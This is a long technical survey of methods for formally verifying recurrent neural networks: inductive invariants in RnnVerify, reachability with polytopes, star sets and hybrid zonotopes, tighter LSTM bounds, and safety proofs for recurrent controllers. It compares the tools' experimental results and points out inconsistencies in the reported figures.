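Jacoby and colleagues' general point is correct, but the numbers they chose do not demonstrate it. With slopes of 8 for a and 2 for b, the next value of a is at most 8(t − 1) + 2(t − 1) + 3, or 10t − 7. At step 3 this is 23, within the limit of 24, so the bound on a holds for the whole horizon. However, a slope of 2 is too small for b, because an input of 3 at the first step takes b to 6. The slope for b must therefore be at least 6. With that slope, the bound on a does fail, because at step 2 its next value can be as high as 8 + 6 + 3 = 17, and the limit is 16.

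To find slopes that work together, they write the conditions for all the units in a layer as a mixed-integer linear programme, the same type of problem that RNSVerify produces by unrolling. The unknowns are now the slopes. For the two-unit example, write α for the upper slope of a and β for that of b, with both lower slopes at 0. The inductive check then requires the following at t = 1, 2 and 3:

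α(t − 1) + β(t − 1) + 3 ≤ αt

β(t − 1) + 6 ≤ βt

The condition for b simplifies to β ≥ 6, and the condition for a simplifies to α ≥ β(t − 1) + 3. At step 3, with β = 6, α must be at least 15. For a horizon of T_max, α must be at least 6·T_max − 3, so this invariant depends on the horizon as well. For 20 steps, the slope α would have to be at least 117. Even for three steps the bound is loose, since it allows a to reach 45 when the true maximum is 18 (from the inputs 3, 3 and −3).

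The programme has a set of conditions for every time step, so it grows with the horizon. Jacoby and colleagues stress that it is still much easier to solve than an unrolled network, because each programme covers only one layer. In their experiments it was never the slowest part. They suggest including only some of the time steps if it does become slow, and relying on the inductive check to catch any mistakes. In this example the first and last steps are enough, because both sides of each condition are linear in t, so a condition that holds at both ends also holds in between. They also describe a search that adjusts one slope at a time without a programme. Each adjustment takes less computation, but the search usually needs more of them.

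The solver can also minimise an objective function, and Jacoby and colleagues suggest the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower slopes, which favours tight bounds. If the resulting invariant does not prove the property, they run the solver again and require every slope to be tighter by at least a small amount.

In principle, this second run should find nothing. If two sets of slopes pass the inductive check, so does the set formed by taking the smaller upper slope and the larger lower slope for each unit. Any state within these combined bounds is within both original bounds, so the next state is too. There is therefore one tightest set of slopes for a given horizon, and minimising the objective finds it. In the example, both slopes can take their smallest possible values, 6 and 15, at the same time. Unless the solver stops early or makes rounding errors, a failure after the first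 run means that the property is false or that the template cannot prove it.

### How RnnVerify did on speaker recognition

RnnVerify reads a trained network, builds the snapshot, uses the mixed-integer programme to propose slopes, and checks them. It then tries to prove the property, using Marabou, an existing verifier for feed-forward networks, to answer the queries.

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six networks trained to recognise which of 20 people is speaking. Each network has 40 inputs, one or two recurrent layers, five layers of 32 ReLUs without memory, and 20 outputs, one per speaker. In total, each has about 220 neurons, two to eight of which have memory.

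The queries concern local robustness. Jacoby and colleagues chose 25 input vectors and repeated each one at every time step to make a sequence. For every horizon from 2 to 20, they recorded which speakers scored highest and second highest at the last step. RnnVerify then had to prove that the runner-up's score could not reach the winner's if each input number changed by at most 0.01. The changes could differ between time steps, so at a horizon of 20 each query covered variations in 800 numbers. With six networks, 25 vectors and 19 horizons, there were 2,850 queries.

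RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them, or 67%. The other 931 were inconclusive. The results differ sharply between networks, each of which had 475 queries:

| Memory units | Queries proved | Share | Proved at horizon 5 | At horizon 10 | At horizon 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 475 | 100% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| 2 + 2 | 475 | 100% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| 4 | 336 | 71% | 25 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
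| 4 + 2 | 329 | 69% | 19 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| 4 + 4 | 240 | 51% | 25 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| 8 | 64 | 13% | 2 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

The two smallest networks account for almost half of the proofs. On the network with eight units in one layer, RnnVerify proved all 25 queries at a horizon of 2, five at a horizon of 3, and two at each horizon from 4 onwards. It did much better on the network with two layers of four units, which has the same total. This suggests that the number of units feeding one another within a layer matters more than the total, though six networks, each trained once, are too few to be sure.

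RnnVerify also proved fewer queries as the horizon grew, from all 150 at a horizon of 2 to 87 of 150 at a horizon of 20. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the linear bounds loosen over time while the real values usually do not grow much, as in the example of the unit that halves its memory. In a few cases the number of proofs rose slightly at a longer horizon, which they attribute to numerical instability in the solvers. Some rises could occur without any numerical error, because each query compares the scores at its own last step, and the winner and runner-up may not be the same speakers at every horizon. A proof for horizon 8 therefore does not imply one for horizon 7.

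Queries took a median of 5.39 seconds and a mean of 48.67 seconds, and the slowest took 5,701 seconds, about an hour and a half. RnnVerify spent 85% of its time checking candidate invariants, so a faster feed-forward verifier would speed it up considerably, but would not help with the inconclusive queries, because RnnVerify ran to completion on all of them.

The network with four units in one layer took more than half of the total time. On the network with 4 + 4 units, the average time fell from 42 seconds at horizon 4 to 3 seconds at horizon 7, while the number of proofs fell from 25 to 9. Some of the short times therefore come from failed proof attempts, and the median of 5.39 seconds is not the typical time for a proof.

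### The comparison with unrolling

Jacoby and colleagues also compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify, Akintunde and colleagues' unrolling tool. They trained another, smaller network with a single hidden layer for the comparison, because technical limits in RNSVerify's implementation ruled out using the other six networks. Both tools reported a proof for every query from horizon 2 to 20, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with the horizon. In a separate test at horizon 180, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

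This is good evidence that the cost of the snapshot method depends much less on the horizon. But the test at 180 steps was a single query on a very small network, for which RnnVerify easily found suitable bounds at every horizon tested. On the network with eight memory units, the main problem was the quality of the bounds, and an inconclusive answer is less useful than a proof, even if it comes faster.

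The comparison also does not show how well unrolling would work on the six larger networks. By Jacoby and colleagues' count, unrolling the eight-unit network for 20 steps adds 19 × 8 = 152 nodes to its 228 neurons, apart from the extra inputs. The network would not double in size, because most of its neurons have no memory and the query concerns only the last output, but the added nodes could still make verification much harder. Avoiding copies should help more with networks that have hundreds of memory units, which the experiment did not include.

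### What the 1,919 proofs cover

Each test sequence repeats one vector up to 20 times, which does not resemble speech and is the easy case for the snapshot method. Tran and colleagues, who reused the vectors in 2023, describe them as randomly generated, so they may not come from recordings. A result for 25 such vectors is mainly a test of the tool and gives little information about how robust the networks would be in use.

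Jacoby and colleagues call a network robust around an input once RnnVerify has proved that the second-placed speaker cannot catch up with the first, but a third speaker might still do so. Suppose the top three scores are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90, and that the allowed changes barely affect the first two but can raise the third by 0.2. The query is UNSAT, yet a small change to the input can still alter the answer. Proving local robustness in the usual sense would take 19 comparisons for each input, one for every other speaker. Tran and colleagues considered all the speakers and found counterexamples on the small comparison network where RnnVerify had reported proofs, although the difference in the queries may not explain all of them.

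Jacoby and colleagues also treat the network's output as the correct answer. If the network assigns a recording to the wrong speaker, a robustness proof shows only that it will make the same mistake after small changes to the recording. A randomly generated vector has no correct speaker to compare with. This is a reasonable way to test a verifier, but the proofs don't measure the network's accuracy.

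Jacoby and colleagues acknowledge that the allowed change of 0.01 is also arbitrary. They do not report how the success rate varies with it. A larger change would include more inputs on which the network could fail and would also loosen the bounds, so the 67% success rate applies only to a change of 0.01.

The 931 inconclusive queries are the hardest to interpret because Jacoby and colleagues do not know how many are real violations and how many are true properties that the linear template could not prove. A search for adversarial inputs around the same vectors could have confirmed some of the violations, but they report no such search. So the drop from 475 proofs to 64 could mean that the template works badly for eight interacting units, that the eight-unit network is much less robust, or both.

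## Following sets of hidden states from step to step

RnnVerify proposes a bound on the memory and then checks whether it holds, whereas reachability analysis computes the bound from the network itself. The analysis starts with the network's possible initial hidden states, usually just zero, and computes every state the network can reach after one step with any allowed input. This reachable set is the starting point for the second step, and so on up to the horizon. At each step, the analysis also checks whether any state in the set can give a forbidden output.

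Each step needs only one copy of the network. For the toy network, the reachable set is always an interval, but with several hidden units the set has one dimension per unit and can take a complicated shape. The main choice is how to describe that shape closely without the description growing too large.

### When the set stops growing

The calculation covers only the steps computed so far. A guarantee for any number of steps needs a set of hidden states that the network cannot leave in one step, whatever allowed input it receives. If the starting state is in the set, all later states are too. Such a set is an inductive invariant, described as a region instead of a formula.

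A region like this can exist even when the step-by-step calculation never settles. For the memory unit that halves its old value, the reachable set grows slightly at every step but stays between 0 and 6, and a step from any value in that interval lands back inside it. To find the interval, an analysis has to enlarge the set further than the last step requires and then test the result. Enlarging it too far may include forbidden states. Enlarging the set doesn't help for the toy network, because its total can grow without limit.

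### A network trained to make decisions

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) applies both ideas to a network trained for a neuroscience experiment. In the random dot motion task, a person or animal watches dots that move in random directions but drift left or right on average, then looks in the direction of the drift. Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on the same task, hoping they will be easier to analyse than a brain.

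The network has seven hidden units and runs for 110 steps: 10 of waiting, 50 of stimulus and 50 of response. During the stimulus, one input gives a noisy measurement of the motion, positive for one direction and negative for the other. A second input switches from 0 to 1 when it is time to respond. The network chooses +1 if its last ten outputs are all at least 0.5, and −1 if they are all at most −0.5. Otherwise it makes no choice.

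Zhang and colleagues define three properties:

- **Property 1:** if every stimulus value is above a positive threshold, the network chooses +1, and if every value is below a negative threshold, it chooses −1.
- **Property 2:** the choice stays the same if a single stimulus value points strongly the other way.
- **Property 3** concerns changes of mind, which they define as a jump of more than 1 between consecutive outputs near the end.

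Property 2 is relevant to a dispute about how subjects decide. In classical theories, they add up the evidence over time, while in some newer ones a single strong moment can trigger the choice. A counterexample would be a sequence in which one value outweighs the other 49. The experiments cover Properties 1 and 2, with Property 3 left for later work.

In a variant of Property 1, only the average stimulus has to exceed the threshold. This version is harder to satisfy, because it covers every sequence that Property 1 covers and many more, although Zhang and colleagues call it weaker.

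### Cutting a set into polytopes

Zhang and colleagues describe the reachable set as a collection of convex polytopes, which are regions with flat faces, such as triangles and boxes. A ReLU network bends a polytope only where a ReLU switches between active and inactive. A solver therefore lists the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that can occur within the polytope, and the tool cuts the polytope into one piece per combination. The step is linear on each piece, so the tool only has to move its corners. The result is exact apart from rounding errors.

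Polytopes also avoid the spurious counterexample that separate bounds caused for the two memory units storing ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The possible states form two line segments, from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 3). The smallest convex polytope containing both is the triangle with their endpoints as corners. This triangle still includes impossible states such as (1, 1), but the two units' values never sum to more than the true maximum of 3.

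The difficulty is the number of pieces, since seven ReLUs allow up to 128 combinations and each piece can split again at the next step. To limit this, the tool makes a quick interval estimate of where each polytope can lead by the last step before cutting it, and drops the polytope if the estimate is safe.

If too many polytopes remain, the tool can merge them. In the experiments, when there were more than 50, it replaced the pieces of each polytope with a single convex polytope around them. If a merged polytope later overlapped the unsafe region, the tool resumed from the stored pieces. Researchers call this counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

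The other option is to look for an invariant. The tool takes a polytope P and computes its image after one step. If the image lies inside P, no state in P can lead outside it while the inputs stay in the same range, so the tool can stop following P. Otherwise, it pushes the faces of P outwards until P contains the image, then checks again. If P grows into the unsafe region, the tool returns to the exact image and tries again from the next step.

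Each invariant holds for only one phase, because the input range changes between phases. Zhang and colleagues use invariants to reduce computation within the 110 steps, but some of the resulting proofs should extend beyond those steps. The inputs are constant during the response phase, so if every polytope ends up inside a safe invariant there, the network keeps its choice however long the phase lasts.

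### Results on the decision task

For Property 1, Zhang and colleagues tested 30 ranges of stimulus values, with a limit of 100 minutes per range. They compared their methods with NNV, an existing verification tool that uses star sets. The table shows how many ranges each method settled. The easy ranges are those that interval estimates alone can settle.

| Method | Easy (19) | Hard, positive (8) | Hard, negative (3) | Total |
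|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact polytopes | 19 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| Merging and refinement | 19 | 7 | 0 | 26 |
| Invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 | 27 |
| NNV, exact | 16 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| NNV, approximate | 19 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

(Zhang and colleagues print a total of 25 for merging and refinement, but their own rows add up to 26.)

Invariants helped most on the hard positive ranges, where the main obstacle was the number of polytopes. They cut the average time from 3,105 to 1,134 seconds, counting each timeout as 6,000 seconds. On the hard negative ranges, the polytopes became too complicated, with about 100,000 faces within the first 15 steps. NNV does not store the faces and finished these ranges in half a second. Property 2 had both difficulties, and of its 48 queries, the invariant method settled 23 and NNV's exact method settled 29.

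Property 1 is false for three ranges, all around 0.001, the weakest positive stimulus, and holds for the other 27. The proofs cover infinitely many untested sequences, but the ranges contain very few of the sequences that the task produces. In training, the stimulus values vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.3. For the strongest stimulus, with a mean of 1.024, the widest range tested runs from about 0.63 to 1.66, and all 50 values stay inside it in only about 0.3% of trials. For weaker stimuli this practically never happens.

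The network was also an easy case because it has only seven hidden units, and Zhang and colleagues adapted its training to make it smaller and easier to verify. Their tools use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the proofs depend on rounding errors being harmless, which they believe is the case. When they tried a model checker with exact arithmetic, it needed more than 20 hours for variants of Property 1.

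### Star sets

A star set describes a region without listing its faces or corners. It consists of a centre c, some direction vectors v_1, …, v_m, and linear constraints on the coefficients α_1, …, α_m:

{c + α_1v_1 + … + α_mv_m, where Cα ≤ d}

The matrix C and the vector d contain the constraints. To apply a layer's weights, the analysis multiplies the centre and the vectors by the weight matrix, adds the layer's biases to the centre, and leaves the constraints unchanged. To add a new input, it appends the input's vectors and constraints to the existing ones. Both operations take little computation, which is why Tran and colleagues chose star sets for recurrent networks.

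In the toy network, the first input is 3α_1, with α_1 between −1 and 1. The ReLU leaves 3α_1 unchanged if α_1 is positive and otherwise gives 0. The analysis therefore splits the star into two, one with the vector 3 and the constraint α_1 ≥ 0, and one with the vector 0 and the constraint α_1 ≤ 0. The second input adds 3α_2 to both, and both split again. After five steps there are 32 stars, one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs in the unrolled network. The exact method avoids building that network but may have to work through all the same combinations. With n hidden units and p ReLU outputs, there can be up to 2^(Tn+p) stars after T steps.

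The stars also keep a coefficient for every earlier input, so they get larger as the run goes on. But a star containing a violation gives the full set of input sequences that cause it, whereas a SAT answer from a snapshot network gives only the values at one moment.

On the small network that Jacoby and colleagues used to compare RnnVerify with unrolling, the number of stars stayed far below the worst case. At horizon 20, ten of the 25 test vectors needed only one star each. The worst vector needed 3 stars at horizon 5, 34 at horizon 10, 377 at horizon 15 and 4,181 at horizon 20, where verification took over six minutes. The exact method was on average about ten times faster than RNSVerify at horizon 20.

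It also found that the network was not robust around 12 of the 25 vectors at horizon 20, although RnnVerify had reported a proof for all of them. When Tran and colleagues raised the allowed change from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still reported 25 proofs. RnnVerify compares the winner only with the runner-up, but that is unlikely to explain proofs at a hundred times the original allowed change. An error in the tool or in its encoding of the queries seems more likely. Such an error would not affect the soundness lemma for the snapshot reduction.

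### One star instead of many

To keep the number of stars down, Tran and colleagues also have an approximate method that never splits. Suppose a ReLU's input z can lie anywhere between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The method gives the ReLU's output y a new coefficient of its own and three constraints:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of y against z, these constraints form a triangle around the ReLU. When l = −3 and u = 3, for example, the true output at z = 0 is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 1.5. Finding the tightest l and u takes two linear programmes per ReLU. A setting called the relaxation factor controls how many ReLUs get rough estimates instead.

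Tran and colleagues ran this method on the six speaker-recognition networks from the RnnVerify experiments, with the same 25 vectors and the same tolerance. These are the results at horizon 20, using linear programmes for all the bounds:

| Memory units | Proved by RnnVerify | Proved with star sets | Mean time, RnnVerify | Mean time, star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 5.0 s | 0.08 s |
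| 2 + 2 | 25 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 8.3 s | 91.7 s |
| 4 | 12 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 150.8 s | 0.13 s |
| 4 + 2 | 15 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 14.1 s | 14.3 s |
| 4 + 4 | 8 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 2.6 s | 509.0 s |
| 8 | 2 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 14.4 s | 10.6 s |

For the four larger networks over all horizons, Tran and colleagues report 1,672 proofs with star sets and 1,241 with RnnVerify, a gain of about 35%. The full results in their appendix add up to 1,666 and 968 instead. The 968 almost matches the 969 that Jacoby and colleagues reported, so the real gain was probably about 72%.

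On the eight-unit network, RnnVerify completed 64 proofs out of 475, which left open whether the network was fragile or the straight-line bounds were too loose. Star sets proved 364, even though they had to rule out every other speaker and not only the runner-up, so most of RnnVerify's inconclusive answers came from the bounds. The result for the 2 + 2 network is harder to interpret, because its 16 missing proofs at horizon 20 could be due to the triangles or to false proofs reported by RnnVerify.

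Tran and colleagues describe their approximate method as 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier ones. This holds for some networks, but on the 4 + 4 network at horizon 20 the method was almost 200 times slower than RnnVerify. RnnVerify's short times there come largely from failed attempts. Using rough estimates for all the bounds cut the time from 509 seconds to 0.43, but also reduced the number of proofs from 21 to 12.

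### Forward and backward through a closed loop

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), Yuhao Zhang and Xiangru Xu consider a recurrent network that controls a second recurrent network, which models a physical system. The output of the loop at one step becomes its input at the next, so the starting state x_1 determines every later step.

They describe sets of states with hybrid zonotopes. Like a star set, a hybrid zonotope has a centre and a list of vectors, but some of its coefficients can only be −1 or 1:

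{c + G_cξ + G_bβ, where A_cξ + A_bβ = b}

Each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1, and each entry of β is exactly −1 or 1. A binary coefficient can indicate whether a ReLU is active, so one hybrid zonotope with k binary coefficients can represent up to 2^k convex pieces without a separate list of sets.

At each step, a hidden layer combines its own previous state with the new output of the layer below. Both depend on the same x_1, so treating them separately would mix values from different runs. For example, if x_1 is between −1 and 1, the values x_1 and −x_1 always sum to 0, but separate intervals allow any sum from −2 to 2. Zhang and Xu avoid this by making the two sets share their coefficients and constraints, so that only values from the same run are paired.

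They use the same device to build a state-pair set, which contains every pair (x_1, x_t) of a starting state and the state it leads to at step t. For a loop that subtracts 1 from its state at each step and stops at 0, the state-pair set for step 3 consists of the pairs (x_1, ReLU(x_1 − 2)). Restricting x_1 to between 0 and 3 gives the forward reachable set, which contains the values of x_3 from 0 to 1. Restricting x_3 to at least 2 gives the backward reachable set, which contains all starting states of at least 4. If the unsafe region is x_3 ≥ 2, these are exactly the starting states to avoid.

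The size of the set's description depends on the number of undecided ReLUs, those whose input range includes both negative and positive values. Each one adds four continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and three equations, so the description grows only linearly. However, checking whether the set overlaps the unsafe region can still take exponential time, because the check is a mixed-integer linear programme and each binary coefficient can double the work. RNSVerify's programmes for unrolled networks have the same difficulty. Zhang and Xu's method leaves out every ReLU that the bounds already settle, but the set keeps the coefficients and equations for the undecided ones from all earlier steps.

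To limit computation, Zhang and Xu cap the number of binary coefficients. For an undecided ReLU with input bounds α and β, the triangle from the previous method has area −αβ/2. Bounds of −3 and 3 give an area of 4.5, while −0.1 and 3 give 0.15. They rank the undecided ReLUs from all layers and time steps by this area, treat the highest-ranked ones exactly, and use the triangle for the rest. Raising the cap never makes the computed set larger, and with a high enough cap the set is exact. However, the ranking doesn't account for the time step at which each ReLU occurs, and an error at the first step has more steps in which to spread than an equally large one at the last.

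Zhang and Xu's main example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers. One network with four memory units models the carts, and another with eight controls them. Up to step 5 there are nine undecided ReLUs, so nine binary coefficients give the exact sets. With only two, the sets are visibly larger. They also compute which starting states reach a chosen unsafe region at step 5. The demonstration uses a small system and gives no run times or comparison with other tools. It covers only 0.4 seconds of motion, because the steps are a tenth of a second apart. A safety proof of this kind holds only up to the chosen horizon.

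### How small errors build up

A triangle that is slightly too large at one step gives a reachable set that is slightly too large, and the next step starts from that set. The following network shows how far this can go:

d_t = ReLU(d_{t-1} + ReLU(x_t) − ReLU(−x_t) − x_t), with d_0 = 0

Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the terms after d_{t-1} cancel and the state is always 0. But for inputs between −3 and 3, the triangles allow ReLU(x_t) to be 1.5 and ReLU(−x_t) to be 0 when x_t is 0. The upper bound on the state therefore rises by 1.5 at every step, to 7.5 after five steps and 30 after twenty. If the network halved its stored value at each step, the earlier errors would halve too, and the bound would stay below 3.

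Treating x_t ≥ 0 and x_t ≤ 0 as separate cases removes the error for that step, because both inner ReLUs are then exact. Doing this at all twenty steps would mean about a million combinations, while five steps need only 32 but leave the bound at 22.5.

### Tighter planes for LSTM gates

One way to reduce the build-up is to tighten each approximation. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for LSTM networks, where the hardest part to approximate is the product of a sigmoid and a tanh. The graph of this product is a curved surface above a rectangle of possible inputs. A verifier encloses the surface between an upper and a lower plane. Together with the four sides of the rectangle, these planes form the prism of the title, a box with a sloping top and bottom.

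An earlier tool, Prover, places each plane to minimise its average distance from the surface at sample points. The new tool, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of two quantities. The first is the gap between the planes at the centre of the rectangle, which determines the volume of the prism. The second is the difference in height between each plane's corners and its centre, which is a proxy for the surface area. After trying weights in steps of 0.001, Lin and colleagues chose 0.674 for the gap and 0.326 for the corners.

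Optimising the two planes together gives the same result as optimising them one at a time, because both quantities in the paper's sum, and the constraints, split into one part for the upper plane and one for the lower. This contradicts the paper's argument that earlier methods lose accuracy by choosing the planes independently. The corner term, which favours flatter planes, is probably the more important change. A second version of the tool divides the rectangle into up to 16 parts, computes planes for each, and searches for the weighted combination that best proves the property.

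Lin and colleagues tested DeepPrism on four datasets for image classification, speech recognition and sentiment analysis, and report that it verified robustness more accurately than earlier tools. To tighten a bound at a late time step, DeepPrism rewrites the bound in terms of the layer before, then the layer before that, until it reaches the original inputs. This process goes back through a copy of the network for every earlier step, so DeepPrism is not a direct method, even though it never passes the whole unrolled network to an exact solver.

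### Splitting only where it matters

Lin and Hong keep the existing approximations and split a few neurons. Their tool first tries to prove robustness with linear bounds alone. If that fails, it lists the neurons at each time step whose input range includes both signs and uses SHAP to estimate how much each one contributes to the predicted class's score. It keeps the top five and splits them one at a time into positive and negative cases, earliest first, because an early split can tighten the bounds at every later step. After each split it recomputes those later bounds for both cases. The proof succeeds only if the tool can prove robustness in every case.

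Lin and Hong illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose the score of the correct class is at least 0.18 and a rival's is at most 0.21, so the proof fails. After one split, the bounds are 0.23 and 0.19 in the first case and 0.27 and 0.17 in the second. The correct class scores higher in both, so no further split is necessary.

In the experiments, the tool increased the allowed change to the input in steps of 0.001 until the linear bounds failed, then tried splitting at that level. The table gives the combined results for ReLU networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden units, with 50 inputs for each network.

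| Task | Time steps | Proofs that failed without splitting | Recovered by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 images, fed in as sequences | 8 | 140 | 89 (64%) |
| CIFAR10 images, fed in as sequences | 32 | 150 | 47 (31%) |
| Handwritten digits, as pen strokes | 30 | 150 | 54 (36%) |
| Handwritten digits, as pen strokes | 45 | 150 | 19 (13%) |

Recovery falls as sequences get longer because the number of splits is fixed while the errors keep accumulating. It also fell for small LSTMs on handwritten digits, where splitting recovered 112 of 176 failed proofs at two time steps and 42 of 200 at seven. Because sigmoid and tanh are smooth, the tool searches for the best place to split them instead of always splitting at zero. A recovered proof may also be a modest gain, since it shows only that splitting worked at the first level where the linear bounds had failed, 0.001 above the last level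 they could prove.

Splitting always takes extra time, and an input that remains unproved may still be robust. Lin and Hong carry each split through the unrolled network, so their method, like DeepPrism, is not direct. Both tools prove robustness around one given sequence of fixed length, so a longer sequence needs a new proof.

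## Proving that a recurrent agent stays safe forever

A controller often has no fixed stopping time. A network that balances a pole may have to keep going for hours, so it needs an unbounded safety guarantee, one that covers every future step. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) proposed a way to prove this for systems with a recurrent controller. The paper is an extended abstract and reports no experiments. In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues extended the approach to several agents and a much wider range of properties, and tested it on small control problems.

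### The controller and its environment

In a speaker-recognition query, the allowed inputs are fixed in advance. A controller's inputs depend on its own earlier outputs, because each action changes what it observes next. At step t, the agent combines its observation of the environment's state x_t with its hidden state h_t. It then produces an action a_t and a new hidden state, and the environment moves on:

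(a_t, h_{t+1}) = r(o(x_t), h_t)

x_{t+1} ∈ τ(x_t, a_t)

The function r is the recurrent network, and o gives the part of the state that the agent can observe. The relation τ gives a set of possible next states, because wind or other disturbances may affect the outcome. The model does not include probabilities for these states, so a proof has to cover all of them, however unlikely. An invariant has to describe x and h together, since the same pole angle may be safe with one hidden state and dangerous with another.

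Hosseini and colleagues write the properties in linear temporal logic, a logic for describing whole runs of a system. The basic statements are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the angle is at most 0.1". Operators specify when these hold. "Always" means at every step from now on, "eventually" means at some step, and "until" means that one statement holds up to the point where another becomes true. Operators can be nested, so "eventually always at the target" means that the agent arrives and stays, while "always eventually at the target" allows it to leave as long as it keeps coming back. A system satisfies a formula only if every possible run does.

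### Why the time limit matters

A formula is bounded if it concerns a fixed number of steps, such as "the pole stays up for the next 20 steps". If the network and the environment are both piecewise linear, bounded formulas are decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether they hold. A finite list of linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables for the ReLUs, describes the possible states after each step. A violation within 20 steps is therefore a solution to a finite mixed-integer linear programme, and a solver can check whether one exists.

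Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable, because a system of this kind can imitate any computer program. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) sketches the argument for agents without memory. It starts from a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer whose head reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Two real numbers in the environment's state store the tape, one for the part to the left of the head and one for the part to the right.

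A small example shows how ReLUs can work with such a number. Write the symbols A and B as the digits 1 and 3 after a decimal point, so that BAA becomes v = 0.311. The first symbol is then given by

s = ReLU(10v − 2) − ReLU(10v − 3)

The value s is 0 for A and 1 for B. The expression 10v − 1 − 2s removes the first symbol and leaves 0.11, while (v + 3)/10 puts a B back at the front. Moving the head along the tape means taking a symbol from one number and adding it to the other. All these operations are piecewise linear, so one step of the system can carry out one step of the machine.

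The formula "the system eventually reaches the accepting state" is then true exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided every such formula would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The same holds for "always", because the system always avoids the accepting state exactly when the program never halts.

In this construction the environment does all the computing and the agent does nothing, but Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues note that the roles can be reversed. A recurrent network can also compute in its own memory. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) describes how a single hidden unit can store a whole input string. For example, the update h_t = ReLU(10h_{t-1} + c_t) stores the inputs 3, 1 and 4 as 314. The paper also cites Siegelmann and Sontag's 1995 result that a recurrent network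 with 886 hidden units can simulate any Turing machine in real time.

These constructions need numbers with unlimited digits. A network on real hardware has finitely many states, so a program could in principle check them all, but 16 hidden values of 32 bits each already have 2^512 combinations, which is too many to check in practice. The methods below therefore sometimes return "unknown".

### Interval bounds and exact constraints

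Hosseini and colleagues use two methods for bounded formulas. The first, bound propagation through time, keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number in the environment and the hidden state, and updates these bounds at each step. If the property holds for all values within the bounds, it is true. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because the violation may occur only in states that the system can't reach.

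Their example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and one stored value, which starts at 0:

z_t = ReLU(ReLU(x_2 − x_1) − ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1})

Here x_1 and x_2 are the two inputs at the current step. The first inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, so their difference lies between −2 and 1. Interval bounds therefore allow z to rise by 1 at every step, giving a range of 0 to t after t steps. This range is tight enough to prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but too loose to prove it after three.

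In fact z never leaves 0. The first inner ReLU reaches 1 only when x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1, and the second reaches 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the two cannot happen together. If x_2 is at least x_1, the difference is (x_2 − x_1) − (x_1 + x_2) = −2x_1. If x_2 is smaller, the difference is −(x_1 + x_2). Neither is ever positive, so a stored value of 0 stays at 0. The condition z = 0 is therefore an inductive invariant and proves the property for sequences of every length. (It is also a straight-line bound with slope 0, so RnnVerify's template could express it.)

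The last step of the pseudocode for bound propagation contains a mistake. It tests the property only at the box's lowest and highest corners, which is not enough when a property subtracts one number from another. If p and q both lie between 0 and 1, p − q is 0 at both corners but reaches 1 at p = 1 and q = 0. The test should use the upper bound for p and the lower bound for q. The properties in the Cart Pole, Pendulum and Lunar Lander experiments limit one quantity at a time, so this mistake would not affect them.

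The second method, recursive mixed-integer linear programming, is exact. It gives the solver variables for the state and memory at each step, together with constraints that link them to the previous step. For a ReLU with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues give the standard encoding of the output y, using a variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

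y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ uδ

y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, these constraints force y = z. When δ = 0, they force y = 0.

The recursive encoding avoids building an unrolled network, but it still adds variables at every step, and the solver has to handle all the steps together. It describes each memory update only once, so eight steps need eight copies of the recurrent layer, compared with 36 in RNSVerify.

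Hosseini and colleagues combine the two methods in what they call adaptive splitting. They use interval bounds to find ReLUs whose inputs cannot change sign, then remove the corresponding yes-or-no variables. In the example, x_1 + x_2 is never negative, so the plain sum can replace its ReLU. This leaves two undecided ReLUs per step instead of three, which cuts the possible combinations over three steps from 512 to 64.

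### How much faster the encoding is

Hosseini and colleagues compared the methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags in a changing wind. The controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The property is that the craft's angle stays below a given limit after t steps. These are the times for a limit of π/20, or 9 degrees:

| Steps | RNSVerify (unrolling) | Recursive encoding | With interval bounds and splitting |
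|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 s | 6.7 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 437.1 s | 27.1 s | 14.1 s |
| 5 | 7,972.0 s | 80.4 s | 49.6 s |
| 8 | over 10,000 s | 393.9 s | 287.4 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 2,241.2 s | 553.3 s |

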